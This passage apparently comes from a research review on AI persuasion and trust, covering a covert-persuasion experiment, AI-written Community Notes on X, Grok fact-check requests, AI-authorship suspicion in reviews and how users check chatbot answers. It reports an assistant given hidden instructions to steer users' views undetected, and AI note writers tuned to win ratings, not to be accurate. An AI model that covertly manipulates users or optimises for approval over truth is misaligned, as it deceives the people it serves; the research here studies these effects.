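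The brevity of the argument probably matters more. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot that argued openly. Secrecy itself seems a less likely obstacle, because a hidden agenda shifted attitudes in a pilot where people were already discussing the topic in question. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. This difference fell to about 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer detectable by the final survey.

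The experiment provides less evidence about whether more exposure to persuasion has a larger effect. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict which participants would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their attitudes shifted no more than the bottom third's. Even 1.87 brief mentions in eight weeks is very little, so this result doesn't show what effect twenty would have.

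Timing also favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions straight after it but may have seen a covert mention weeks earlier. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey that would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In the *Levers* experiments, roughly 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same were true here, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is still four times the covert effect.

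The topic should have helped the covert assistant. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm opinions on it and it relates to everyday worries about money. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion. The two models behind the assistant were also persuasive on the topic. In a separate test, a single open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

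The setting was closer to ordinary use than a survey is, but it still differed from ordinary use. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and the consent form warned them that they might encounter persuasive material. The researchers had also invited almost five million voters, so those who took part were unusually willing. On the other hand, a company determined to persuade its users could do more than add a paragraph of instructions, such as training the model to be more persuasive or having it draw on biased sources.

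### What users noticed

Participants rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary one (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly more likely to be "trying to persuade" them (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it just as much, and the interval rules out a loss of trust larger than about 0.04 standard deviations. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have revealed this assistant's hidden instructions.

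People rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade than a chatbot that discussed autumn, and it changed far more minds than the covert assistant did. This seems to conflict with the label experiments, in which disclosing a chatbot's intentions raised perceived manipulation and reduced its influence. But those experiments varied what people knew about a chatbot that argued equally hard in every group, whereas here the open chatbot argued at length and the covert assistant made a passing remark. People may give a higher rating because they were warned, which goes with less influence, or because the chatbot argued more, which goes with more influence.

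### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes lets volunteers add short corrections, usually with sources, to posts on the social network X. Other volunteers choose which notes to rate and mark each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, and raters see these labelled as AI-generated.

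For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. It used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to search for evidence, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write one. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 written by people on the same set of posts.

Posts were not randomly assigned to AI and human writers. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On posts that received both kinds, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and X's scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. X displayed 13.1 per cent of the AI notes and 18.0 per cent of the human notes, but this difference is weak evidence of their relative quality, because the AI notes had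 a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51.

Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters near the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right. A stricter analysis used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes still had a higher average score (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that would have qualified for display did not differ reliably between AI and human notes. When one person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71 per cent of the time. They rated the AI's note higher in 15.8 per cent of comparisons and the human note higher in 13.2 per cent.

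In these comparisons, raters modestly preferred this AI writer's notes. Raters knew which notes came from an AI, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the label. Raters may also have learned something from one note that affected how they judged the next.

A larger dataset reverses the raw result. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), which covers all AI writers between September 2025 and March 2026, found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human notes. The choice of posts probably explains much of the reversal. On the flagged posts that Li and Bakker studied, human notes did twice as well as human notes in general. The human figure is also lower because about 18 per cent of human notes say that a post is *not* misleading. X never displays such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Leaving them out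 raises the human rate from 8.9 to about 10.8 per cent.

### Helpfulness and credibility

A credibility score is normally an average across readers. X instead tries to separate a note's helpfulness from its political appeal, using a model that treats each rating roughly as a sum:

> rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

X infers people's viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. If 90 per cent of the left-leaning raters and 30 per cent of the right-leaning ones find note A helpful, its average is 78 per cent. If 70 per cent of each group find note B helpful, a simple average ranks A higher. Ignoring differences in raters' leniency and the way the formula shrinks estimates towards zero, X's formula gives A a helpfulness of 60, the midpoint between the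 two groups, and a slant of 30 points either way. B has a helpfulness of 70 and no slant, so the formula ranks B higher.

Helpfulness ratings also differ from credibility ratings, because a note can be accurate and believable but still unhelpful if the post didn't need it. Among ratings below "helpful", 36.6 per cent of those for the AI's notes included the tag "not needed", compared with 25.7 per cent of those for human notes. This often happened because the AI had taken a joke literally. Such a note might well score highly on Appelman and Sundar's message credibility scale.

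Raters tagged AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often (24.0 and 22.6 per cent), but they more often praised the AI's sources and less often called its notes argumentative or biased. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from sourcing and tone rather than perceived accuracy. Requiring agreement between opposing raters should filter out partisan errors, but it does not protect against mistakes that both sides find plausible.

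AI writers can also be designed to earn high ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that a single AI writer, run by X's own Community Notes team, produced 52 per cent of the notes displayed in June 2026. The team trained one of the writer's models on what people had previously found helpful. Other models discard drafts that are unlikely to be rated helpful, and another deletes submitted notes whose early ratings are poor. High ratings therefore partly show that the system has learned what raters like. A separate check of the facts is needed to tell whether it has learned to be accurate or to sound neutral and cite familiar sources.

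Miller and colleagues cite an analysis from before AI writers joined, which found that 97 per cent of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But they evaluated the AI writer only on ratings, speed and use of volunteers' time, not on accuracy. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported in May 2026 that a tiny group of people ran the AI writers. If so, a mistake in one system's methods could recur in a large share of the notes that X displays.

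### Asking Grok in public

People can also ask about a post on X by tagging Grok in a reply, and the chatbot answers publicly within minutes. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025, just after X introduced the feature. The users chose both what to ask about and to ask Grok. Of their requests, 36.6 per cent were for information and another 17.8 per cent were to verify a claim. About four in five requests were replies in an existing conversation.

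Few other people saw the exchanges. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, so Grok probably influences mainly the person who asked. But it is much faster than Community Notes. For 85.7 per cent of the posts that eventually received a displayed note, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared. This order does not show that Grok's answers affected whether anyone wrote a note, and the number of requests about a post did not predict whether it got a helpful one.

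In a random sample of Grok's answers, 76.8 per cent of users asked Grok only once. Bobek and colleagues infer that many people try Grok but use it little. That may be true, but the study did not follow each user's full history, so someone who asked twenty questions could easily appear in the sample once. Even someone who did ask only once might have stopped because the answer was bad, or because it was good and they had no further questions.

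A request for verification doesn't necessarily express distrust of the post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 containing phrases such as "is this true". A language model classified 24.4 per cent of them as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users seemed to tag Grok only to mock the post's author. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 per cent of the posts true, so people questioned about as many posts that Grok rated true as posts it rated false.

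A verdict from Grok doesn't prove whether a claim is true, and Grok's accuracy is hard to determine. Wack and Warren describe research by Renault and colleagues in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9 per cent of verdicts. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3 per cent of the time, so Grok wasn't necessarily wrong when it disagreed with one.

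Bobek and colleagues did not measure whether people believed Grok's answers or whether the answers were correct, which is the information a trust study most needs. A man who asks "@grok is this true?" under a post about a bank failure may accept the answer, or may ignore it and ring his bank, and the public exchange does not show which he did.

### Suspicion in book reviews

Readers also raise the question of AI authorship unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Only 4.4 per cent of the reviews suggested that AI had written the book, but the figure was 35 per cent for books about generative AI.

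Two of the books that reviewers called "AI-generated" came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so these reviewers seem to have meant that the writing was generic. Other accusations had better evidence, such as pictures with obvious errors or an author who didn't seem to exist. In these reviews, unlike in a label experiment, a low opinion of the writing may have led reviewers to believe that AI wrote it.

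Suspicion that a book was AI-written did not visibly hurt it commercially. The most frequently accused book had 4.1 stars out of 5, and accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than others. But Dibia took all the books from those lists, so the sample could not include a book whose sales had collapsed because readers thought it was AI-written. Reviews can show how people express suspicion, but not how much it affects sales.

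### Accepting, checking and challenging

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines how people respond to chatbot answers in 98,007 private conversations that users had either published or agreed to share with researchers. A language model classified the user's next message after each answer as checking (asking for evidence or confirmation), challenging (disputing or correcting the answer), or accepting (carrying on without checking or challenging).

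Of 368,644 replies to answers that could be checked, 28.7 per cent checked or challenged the answer. These replies were concentrated particularly in conversations about technical problems and those in which people sought information. The model's labels were reasonably precise, since a human reviewer agreed with 89 per cent of its "check" labels and 92 per cent of its "challenge" labels. The researchers did not measure how many checks or challenges the model missed.

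Users often had few sources to check. About 32 per cent of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3 per cent contained a written-out web address. A small audit suggested that a third of the mentions of authority were wrongly flagged. After correcting for this, answers that mentioned an authority still outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to 1. Some links may have disappeared when users exported their conversations, so users may have seen more sources than the researchers did.

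Users were slightly more likely to check answers that expressed uncertainty. The hedging may not have caused the checking, since a hard question can lead a chatbot to hedge and also lead the user to want confirmation.

Visible checking is an imperfect sign of distrust. In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she can renew an expired passport by post. She confirms the answer on the government's website, then returns to ask what size the photograph should be. Her follow-up message counts as accepting. A man asks the same question, writes "Are you sure?", and posts his form when the chatbot says yes. His message counts as checking, although he relied only on the chatbot.

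People also check more when an answer matters more or is easy to verify, whatever they think of the chatbot. If users challenge more answers, they may have become more sceptical, or the chatbot may have started making more mistakes. The researchers can't tell which from the conversations alone, because they did not assess whether the answers were right.

The researchers classified each user's next message, so they had to exclude answers that received no reply. They may therefore have missed the strongest distrust, since a user who thinks an answer is nonsense can close the window and ask someone else.
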